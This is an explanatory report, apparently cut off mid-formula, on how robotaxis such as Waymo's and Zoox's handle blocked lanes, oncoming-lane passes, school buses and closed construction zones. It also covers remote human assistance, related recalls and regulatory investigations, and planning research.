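# How robotaxis handle blocked lanes and failed traffic signals, and what remote human helpers do

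## What a driverless car does when the road does not follow the rules

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. The hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate it make up its automated driving system (ADS). Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest US operator and calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. Most of the time, a robotaxi can drive by the ordinary rules of the road. Occasionally those rules are not enough, such as when a truck blocks the lane, cones close it, the traffic lights lose power, or a police officer waves cars through a red light.

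On a street with one lane in each direction, a delivery driver may stop a truck in the robotaxi's lane, switch on the hazard lights and go into a building. The robotaxi can go around, which puts some or all of the car in the oncoming lane. It can wait, which works if the driver comes back in thirty seconds but not if the unloading takes half an hour. Or it can send a request to a remote agent, a person in an office who looks at the car's camera images and sends back information or advice.

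Much of what outsiders know about remote agents comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its agents to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In practice the three options overlap. Waymo wrote in its letter that the car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

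### The driving loop

An ADS drives by repeating one cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. The software compares these measurements with a stored map to find the car's position and the lanes, signs and signals that should be nearby. It then sorts the measurements into objects, such as a truck, a cyclist or a traffic cone, each with a position and a speed. It predicts where each object that might move will be over the next few seconds. Next it compares possible paths for the car, weighing safety, traffic law and progress, and picks one. Finally, it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

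The delivery truck complicates several of these steps. The software can easily recognise a truck, but it is harder to tell whether the truck is parked or queueing for a red light. That depends on clues such as the hazard lights, the empty cab and the clear road ahead of it. The software also has to predict the movements of the truck, which may pull away, and of the oncoming car, which is still a block away. When planning, it has to accept a path that it would reject on a normal stretch of road.

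Driving failures that look alike can start at different steps. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* attributed this to the system putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second is a recognition fault, so fixing one would not fix the other.

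### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain: the area, types of road and conditions, such as weather, for which its developer designed it. In California, the state approves this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), a regulatory filing, records the approval of an expanded domain on January 11, 2024. A company can also shrink the domain when something goes wrong. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways because it had no finished software fix for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. This remedy is limited because the cars still encounter delivery trucks, cones and power failures on city streets.

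The engineering body SAE International sorts automated driving into levels. At Levels 3 and 4, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its domain. A person in a Level 3 car must be ready to take over when the system signals them to, while a Level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

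The safe stop is called the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an ADS is meant to reach when it cannot continue the trip. Aurora gives the example of pulling off the freeway, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives that of an automated pullover. At Motional, a developer with remote agents in Las Vegas, a car stays in this state if nobody can solve its problem remotely, and the company may send staff to it. It is disputed whether a stop in a live traffic lane qualifies. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, says that a car that pauses there to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

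### Advice and control

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. A remote assistant helps with recognition ("this lane is closed") or planning ("try this path"), and the ADS still checks the result against its own sensors and carries out the manoeuvre. A remote driver takes over the driving loop and depends far more on up-to-date images, so connection delay, which is a fraction of a second for Waymo, matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance.

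Remote agents can still give the car fairly specific directions. In a 2024 post quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*, Waymo said its agents can influence the car's path by marking lanes as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, proposing a path. The car does not have to follow these directions. Waymo's letter to Markey cites a video in which the car holds back from an agent's suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. When the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

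Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a fast road onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's agents may take direct control of a car as a last resort, once it has stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 mph to get it out of a bad position.

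The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe together. The technical distinction between remote driving and remote assistance is real, since a person who only answers the car's questions cannot steer it. But Koopman is right that this does not settle the safety question, because the car can still move based on that person's answer.

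### Two opposite errors

A car that meets an unusual scene can go wrong by stopping when it should move, or by moving when it should stop.

The first error usually produces a stoppage, an unplanned halt in a place where the car obstructs others. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. A police officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A delay of that length is ordinarily a nuisance, but it is a long time for an ambulance crew. Smaller stoppages happened much earlier. Joel Johnson, a YouTuber who has filmed more than 170 Waymo rides, told the Arizona television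 station ABC15 about an early trip on which the car tried to turn right but could not complete the turn because cones stood in the lane.

The standard example of the second error also comes from Austin and involves a school bus. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the car stopped correctly, then sent a confirmation check, which is a request for a remote agent to confirm the car's interpretation of the scene. It asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, so the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

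If engineers make the software more willing to proceed when it is unsure, the car will block fewer streets but enter more closed lanes. Making it more hesitant has the opposite effect. Remote assistance is one way to avoid this trade-off, because the car can stop and get a second opinion, though that takes time and the opinion can be wrong. Software that reads the scene correctly is a better solution because it reduces both errors.

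Motional said in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the figure was about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages show that blocked lanes are no longer the main reason its cars call a human, but not how often the cars still call one.

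Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026 because its cars moved when they should have stopped. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, Rivers reports, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. A critic quoted by ABC15 blamed this kind of failure on "false confidence". That description fits the school bus case less well, because the car's software flagged uncertainty and asked for help, and the false confidence came from the person who answered.

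### The operators and the size of Waymo's service

*Remote assistance investigation report*, from Senator Markey's office, lists seven companies as major US operators: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora hauls freight, May Mobility works largely with transit authorities and ride-hailing companies, and Nuro builds a driving system for other firms' vehicles. Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. Zoox operates under a federal exemption, the first of its kind given to a US manufacturer.

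Waymo operates at a far larger scale than the others and supplies most of the public evidence. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment. The company was then in six cities. Recalls provide a useful independent count because a company has to state how many vehicles have the defect. A December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's system. The June recall covered nearly 4,000 (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*), and two recalls in November each covered 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. The count grew by almost half in about eleven months.

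Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo was aiming for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. With 4,488 cars in the late-November recalls, Waymo would need roughly 3,500 more in about a month to reach the first target.

The number of cities has grown faster than the fleet. Waymo counted 14 cities with public riders after admitting its first passengers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Counts vary by source, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) had already given 15 in August. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

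For distance, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026:

| Area | Million miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 |

These five areas make up the whole total, so the total leaves out the newer cities, where the cars have had the least practice with local streets. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that California alone accounted for 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. An empty car can also block a street, and it has no passenger to call for help.

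A large fleet regularly encounters situations that are rare for any one car. If a situation comes up once every million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it four times a week on average.

### Who oversees the cars

Four public agencies recur in the evidence, two of them federal and two Californian.

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide, collects crash reports from ADS operators, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls.
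- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and incidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations that it has no power to enforce.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless vehicles may operate in the state and where, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".
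- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the carrying of passengers for hire and reviews each operator's passenger safety plan, so that when the DMV approved a new vehicle and more territory for Waymo, the company had to bring an updated plan to the commission, as it did in Waymo's *Advice Letter 4*.

The crash reports that NHTSA collects are the most complete of these records, but they miss much of what happens at blocked lanes and dead signals because they don't cover incidents without a crash. The Waymo car that passed the school bus hit nothing, and Waymo says its cars also hit nothing in the eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026 that led to the freeway recall. Such events become known through recall filings, investigations, bus cameras and complaints from people stuck behind the car.

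## Passing an obstruction by using the oncoming lane

In an oncoming-lane pass, a car goes around an obstruction by driving wholly or partly in the lane for opposing traffic. Before the car passes a delivery truck stopped on a two-lane street, for example, the software has to determine whether the truck will stay put, whether passing is legal, and whether the other lane will stay empty for long enough. It has to keep checking during the pass because any of this can change.

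*Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), a paper on software that monitors automated cars, divides the pass into five phases and sets example clearances for them:

| Phase | Minimum distance to obstruction | Minimum distance to oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching in its own lane | 5 m | none set |
| Moving across | 5 m | 30 m |
| Driving alongside in the oncoming lane | 2 m | 30 m |
| Moving back after the obstruction | 5 m | 20 m |
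| Continuing in its own lane | none set | none set |

These clearances work as alarms during a pass but are little use for deciding whether to start one. An oncoming car 30 m away at 30 mph arrives in just over two seconds, long before the pass is over.

### Parked, queueing or about to move

If the software mistakes a queue at a red light for a parked vehicle, the robotaxi pulls into the oncoming lane beside the queue and has no gap to return to before the junction. Waiting through one green light usually distinguishes a queue from a parked delivery truck, because the queue will move, but the robotaxi holds up the traffic behind it while it waits.

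A parked vehicle can also pull out while the car is passing it. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a method for training driving models, includes an example in which a heavy vehicle, cones and two workers take up the right side of the road. The correct decision is to move left within the lane and pass only if the opposite side is clear and the workers stay out of the car's path. Otherwise, the car should wait. In one of the example's "what if" questions, the heavy vehicle pulls out as the car draws level, narrowing the gap on one side while an oncoming road user may limit it on the other. In another, a worker steps beyond the cones, so the row of cones no longer marks the edge of the danger. In a third, an oncoming vehicle swings towards the centre to get around an obstruction of its own.

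### What the centre line allows

The California Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep to the right half of the road, with exceptions that include overtaking a vehicle moving in the same direction, a right half closed for construction, and a road that is too narrow. Drivers may cross a double solid yellow centre line to turn left, enter or leave a driveway, or make a U-turn, but not to overtake. If one of the two lines is broken, drivers on that side may cross to pass. The code also bars driving on the left within 100 feet (about 30 m) of an intersection, and near a hillcrest or curve that hides oncoming traffic.

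The listed exceptions to the rule against crossing a double yellow line do not include passing a double-parked truck. People still drive around these trucks every day, and a robotaxi that didn't would be stuck until the delivery driver came back. A company that lets its cars cross departs from the letter of the rule, and its decision applies to thousands of cars at once, while a human driver decides for one car on one street.

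Planning software also has to check whether the car can finish the pass before it reaches a junction. When a vehicle partly blocked the lane just before a junction, the program described in *ROSE-Drive* (2026) sometimes began the task of crossing the junction before the car had passed the vehicle. While that task was running, the car could not use the controls it needed to get around the obstruction. Under the revised rule, the program measures the obstruction's far end again and checks whether the road left before the junction has room for half the car's length plus a safety gap. If it does, the car passes the obstruction before crossing the junction.

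### How much clear road the pass needs

Suppose the car will travel a distance D in the opposing lane at speed v_e. That takes D/v_e seconds, during which an oncoming vehicle at speed v_o covers v_o(D/v_e). The two are driving towards each other, so the clear stretch of road, S, has to be long enough for both distances. It also needs a margin, so that the oncoming vehicle is still m seconds away when the car leaves its path:

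S ≥ D + v_o(D/v_e) + v_o·m

The following inputs are illustrative and don't come from any company's software. Let D be 33 m, which would cover a 9 m truck, 5 m of clearance at each end, the car's own 5 m and another 9 m for steering back. Let the car pass at 5 m/s (11 mph), let oncoming traffic travel at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and let the margin be 2 seconds. The car then spends 6.6 seconds in the opposing lane, and

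S ≥ 33 + 88.4 + 26.8 ≈ 148 m

The oncoming vehicle's travel makes up most of the total. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 148 m |
| The car passes at 8 m/s | 115 m |
| The car passes at 2.5 m/s | 237 m |
| Oncoming traffic travels at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 187 m |
| The car pauses for 3 seconds in the opposing lane | 188 m |
| The obstruction is 20 m longer | 222 m |

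Driving slowly makes this manoeuvre more dangerous once the car is in the oncoming lane. Halving the speed adds 88 m to the clear road it needs. Starting from a standstill adds another 22 m, because a car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² takes about 1.7 seconds longer than one already moving at 5 m/s.

A blocked view changes the result even more. If the car can see only 80 m of the opposing lane, it has to plan for a vehicle about to appear at that distance. With the other inputs unchanged, it would then have to pass at about 22 m/s (49 mph). That is too fast beside a parked truck, so the car has to get a better view or wait.

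The same formula helps with the decision to abort if D is now the remaining distance. After the first 20 m, the car has 13 m left and needs only 75 m of clear road. Retreating is easy early in the pass, because at 5 m/s the car can stop in about 4 m with firm braking and its own lane is still open behind the truck. Once it is alongside the truck, it has no lane to go back to, and stopping would leave it facing oncoming traffic. Finishing the pass is then usually the quickest way out, so a planner has to do most of its evaluation of whether to abort before the car draws level with the truck.

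### Seeing past the truck

A robotaxi directly behind a truck can see little of the opposing lane. If its sensor is 10 m behind the truck and 1 m to the right of the truck's left side, the line of sight past the truck's rear corner moves left by 1 m for every 10 m of road. An oncoming car whose outer edge is 3.5 m to the left of the truck's side then starts to become visible at about 45 m. If the robotaxi edges left at the same distance behind the truck until the sensor is 25 cm to the right of the truck's left side, the range increases to about 150 m, just over what the worked example requires. Staying 20 m behind the truck, without edging left, gives a range of about 90 m. These figures assume a straight road with nothing else blocking the view.

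*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) shows how a planner that accounts only for visible traffic can end up in a collision. In the test, a stopped car blocks the lane on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner waits for the oncoming car to pass and then pulls out. Then, 4.4 seconds after the planned lane change, it detects a third vehicle coming towards it. It is already in the opposing lane with no safe path left, so it stops there and the vehicles collide. In a second version, the software adds an imaginary oncoming vehicle at the edge of the car's view and converts that vehicle's predicted movements into possible collision points, which prevent the lane change.

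A car that always assumes hidden traffic is coming may never pull out. Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, trained a planner to edge out to see more. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, in a simulator. The planner receives an outline of the area the sensors can see, the lane lines and the recent tracks of other vehicles. It chooses among short manoeuvres lasting up to three seconds, such as edging out or yielding, instead of issuing separate steering and pedal commands. A separate check predicts where other vehicles will go and cuts a manoeuvre short if it would break a minimum safety distance. During training, hidden vehicles rushed into view at varying times and speeds. The planner gained points for manoeuvres it completed safely, gained none for risky ones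 and lost points for collisions.

Jia and colleagues compared their planner with others over 100 episodes of each test scenario. In one scenario, the car was behind a slow truck that blocked its view ahead on an undivided highway. A planner that considered only visible vehicles often left the car trapped between the truck and oncoming traffic. One that guarded against every position a hidden vehicle might occupy kept following the truck. The new planner slowed down, edged out to see past the truck, and then overtook or dropped back. The second planner's caution would matter more behind a parked truck, because a robotaxi that stayed behind it would not move at all.

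### Searching for a safe plan

Many planners score each possible path for risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking, then choose the one with the lowest total. The weights engineers give these factors determine how long a car waits behind a delivery truck. The car may sit there for half an hour if delay has little weight, or pull out to pass a queue of traffic if crossing the centre line has little weight.

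Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combined this kind of search with planning for hidden traffic. The total cost of a plan is

J = ∫ c(s, a) dt + c_f(s_end)

where c is the cost at each moment of being in situation s and taking action a, and c_f is a final cost for the situation in which the plan ends. The planner builds a tree of possible actions. In the hopeful branch, visible vehicles do what the software predicts and nothing emerges from the hidden areas. For the other branches, the planner works out everywhere that a hidden vehicle could be by then, given how fast it could move and what the car's sensors have already ruled out. It follows the hopeful plan only while a safe fallback remains. As the car moves and sees an area to be empty, the set of possible hidden vehicles shrinks, and the car can go faster without giving up the guarantee.

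The guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the rules, so a driver coming the other way far above the speed limit could defeat it. It also assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues planned only the car's speed, in a simulation with blocked sightlines, and left steering for later work. The method can therefore determine when a car should creep or stop, but nobody has yet shown it performing a whole oncoming-lane pass. Waymo reported three collisions with hidden road users in 2023 and 2024, all at or near intersections. A bus blocked the view in one, a delivery truck in another and an SUV in the third.

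*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested how Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, handled a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The test ran 84 set-ups three times each, and none of the 252 runs ended in a collision. In 84 runs the car passed without stopping, with a smallest gap of 24 cm. In the other 168 it stopped, nearly always between 5.6 and 8.1 m from the vehicle. All the runs without a stop came from the same 28 set-ups, so the program behaved consistently when a scene was repeated. Its choice of when to stop is hard to defend, though, if it passes with a 24 cm gap in one scene and stops 6 m short in another.

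### Learned planners and unfamiliar obstacles

A learned planner gets its driving behaviour from examples or practice, with few or no hand-written rules. Developers usually test these planners in CARLA, a free driving simulator. *TaCarla* (2026) describes several standard CARLA scenarios in which the car must use the oncoming lane to get around parked vehicles, an accident, construction or a group of cyclists. Developers often train and test on the same scenarios, so a high score may mean that the planner has memorised them.

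Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested for this directly. They built 100 pairs of short routes, each pair on the same stretch of road with the same traffic. One route used a familiar scenario and the other changed a single thing, such as the type of obstacle. They ran seven learned planners and combined two measures, a driving score and a success rate, into one number out of 100. For the four best planners, the average drop on the changed routes depended heavily on what the car had to do:

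| Task on the changed route | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|
| Do something new, such as stop for a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | 33.6% |
| Slow or stop for an unfamiliar object | 7.2% |

The planners were much better at braking for obstacles than at driving around them. All four scored between 11 and 23 with obstacles they had never seen, even when the obstacle was large and in plain view. PlanT 2.0, which received the exact position of every object from the simulator, scored 100 at a familiar construction site but 0 after the researchers removed the cones and left the big warning sign. On another route, it swerved widely to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. It had apparently learned to change lanes when small objects were in a certain position, without learning to recognise a blocked lane.

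A fully blocked road is the most worrying case for an oncoming-lane pass, because the car should stay put. In the CARLA simulations, trucks, vans or hay bales filled both lanes. One planner with lidar detected the vehicle in front of it and still planned to drive on at full speed. A rule-based program with the same privileged information as PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 95.3% of all changed routes, so the tasks were possible. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. The seven planners were research models without the extra safety checks that a commercial robotaxi may have.

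Learned planners can also lose track of a vehicle that goes out of sight. In one example from *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026), an existing planner called SparseDrive stopped tracking a road user as soon as another vehicle hid it, then planned a path through the place where that road user was about to be. BeyondSight kept an estimate of the road user's position and left more room. This matters when a car is edging into the oncoming lane, because an oncoming motorcycle can disappear behind a van for a second or two and reappear much closer.

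### Cars on the wrong side of the road

Zoox recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company reports that on August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox searched its data from then until December 5 and found 62 cases in which a car had partly or fully crossed the line without needing to. None led to a collision. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including test cars with human drivers.

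Zoox found several causes. Its software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, changed the route unexpectedly, and made poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic at intersections. Mislabelling is an error in the first step of the pass, when the car judges whether the vehicle ahead has parked. A car that misjudges this may cross the line when it should wait, however well it checks for oncoming traffic. At intersections, the software created a new obstruction while trying to avoid blocking cross traffic. Zoox fixed some of the causes in an update on November 7 and others in another on December 19, three days before the filing.

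Records of Waymo cars in opposing lanes are more scattered. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's fifth-generation system in May 2024 after 22 reports of crashes and apparent traffic violations, according to its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Some of the reports described cars driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby. NHTSA had learned of these from public sources, not from Waymo's crash reports. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed 31 reports. In one case in San Francisco, a Waymo car was in the opposing lane while overtaking "vulnerable road users", a term for people such as cyclists and pedestrians. In another, the car was trying to enter traffic. NHTSA knew of no injuries.

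Two cases from 2026 look less like failed passes. A driver in heavy World Cup traffic in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, filmed a Waymo car stopped to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming vehicles. The Waymo then cut in front of the driver to get back into its lane, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported in November that a Waymo car in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between two Waymos.

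Only one of these four cases, the one with the vulnerable road users, was clearly an attempt to pass something. The cars most often ended up on the wrong side while turning or merging, as did the Zoox car that started that company's inquiry. Neither four cases caught on camera nor a complete list of bad passes would show how risky the manoeuvre is, because nobody has published the number of oncoming-lane passes that robotaxis make.

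### The obstruction that a car must not pass

On an ordinary two-lane road, drivers must stop and stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The bus otherwise resembles a stopped delivery truck, which can also have its lights flashing and may have open road in front of it.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The car stopped, then steered briefly right to avoid hitting the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and drove down its whole left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency judged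 that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo had a wider problem with cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been in place for some time, but it did not cause the problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

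Engineers could have tested the courtesy feature by itself and found nothing wrong, because a change elsewhere in the software caused the problem. The car had also determined that it should wait, but a lower-priority rule then overrode that decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across most of the fleet |
| September 22 | First known case of the fault: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
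| October | Waymo engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the fault |
| October 30 | A company safety committee decides on an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |

With the fix, the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. Every affected car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall.

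Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident. According to the trade site EVMagz, the company said that the bus partly blocked the car's path and that the sensors could not detect the lights or stop sign. If so, a new order of priorities would not have been enough, because the software must detect the flashing lights before it can prioritize them. The update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, but Waymo did not describe them in the filing.

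Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by late November. The district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. The cars involved in those five may have been running the old software, because Waymo didn't finish installing the update until November 17. The five violations therefore may not prove that the fix failed, although some accounts treat them as proof.

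Later cases are harder to explain that way. By mid-January 2026 the Austin count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), and the district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. In the January 12 violation, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, so even a perfect fix to the courtesy feature would not have prevented it. The NTSB is investigating that incident and others in Austin, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route.

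After the November update, Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing that claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many violations they committed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of stopped buses each vehicle met and the criteria the software and remote agents use to decide that a car may pass one.

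On November 6, 2026, the agency replaced its investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that it would look for the causes of those later cases. The blog Bot Mutiny read the filing and noted that the total is confidential. In Austin, at most 10 of the 24 violations known by mid-January came after November 5, so the post-fix incidents NHTSA identified probably include some from later months or other cities.

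Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations may not mean that the cars now drive better, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if a bus camera or a police officer catches it. NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall if it concludes that the fix was inadequate.

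## Closed lanes and construction zones

A robotaxi that misreads a truck in its lane will usually still detect something it must not hit, but a closed lane may be empty. The road can be clear for half a mile, with the workers and machines around the next bend. The robotaxi has to recognize that a row of cones, a sign at the ramp, a notice in a database or a police car weaving across the road means the lane is closed, and stay out even though it could physically drive through.

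Planning software can even rate an empty closed lane as the safest place on the road. Suppose traffic is merging and another vehicle drifts towards the robotaxi, which can either stay close to other cars or move into the empty lane. The software will choose the empty lane unless it has that lane marked as closed and gives the closure enough weight.

Cones also leave gaps that a car about 15 feet long can easily fit through. To close a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph freeway, the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices recommends a diagonal row of cones, called a taper, 780 feet (238 m) long, with the cones no more than 65 feet apart. After the taper, the cones along the edge of the closed lane can be 130 feet apart. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will detect plenty of room between them, so robotaxi software has to join the cones into a line and treat the line as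 a boundary.

### How a car can learn that a lane is closed

Only the car's own sensors show the road as it is now. Cameras can read signs and arrow boards, and lidar can locate cones. But a truck ahead may hide the first sign, a passing vehicle may have knocked cones over, and widely spaced cones may not look like a line until the car is beside them. At 65 mph, the car covers the 238 m taper in about eight seconds, which leaves little time to ask a remote agent. Software can also learn to depend on one clue, as a planner in the *Fail2Drive* tests did with cones.

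If one robotaxi recognises a closure, the operator can warn the cars behind it or route them off the freeway. If the first car fails to recognise the closure, it sends no report, and the next car is likely to make the same mistake because it runs the same software. Even when the first car reports the closure, cars close behind it may reach the cones before anyone has checked the report.

Many road agencies publish their planned work. The US Department of Transportation maintains a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, in which an agency can list a work zone's position, its start and end times and the lanes it affects. A robotaxi can use these data to avoid a closure long before its sensors could detect it. The timing is the least reliable part, because crews start late, finish early or move along the road. The format has a field for whether anyone has verified the start time. An emergency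 closure after a crash may not appear in the data until it is well under way.

An operator can also add closures to the maps stored in its cars. Waymo used map updates as a stopgap in its recall of cars that drove into floodwater. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy combined updated maps with tighter weather limits and had reached every affected vehicle by April 20, 2026. But maps can be wrong or out of date. If a closure is missing from the map, the car has to rely on its sensors, and if a closure stays on the map after the crew has left, cars take needless detours.

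When these sources disagree, it makes sense for an operator to act on weak evidence before the car reaches the entrance ramp, while it can still take another route. If the report is false, the car loses a few minutes on city streets. Acting on the same false report on the freeway might make the car brake or change lanes in fast traffic.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

The first known cases in 2026 of Waymo robotaxis entering closed construction zones happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Road authorities had planned the closures, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo did not say whether it had that information.

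On April 20, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began meeting about the Phoenix cases. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and fixed the root causes.

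Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. His account fits the planning fault Waymo described, in which the car gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) mentioned only the recognition fault.

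A simplified planner shows how the two faults combine. Let H be the cost it assigns to a hazard in the car's own lane, p its estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, and Z the penalty for driving in a closed lane. It moves over if

H > p × Z

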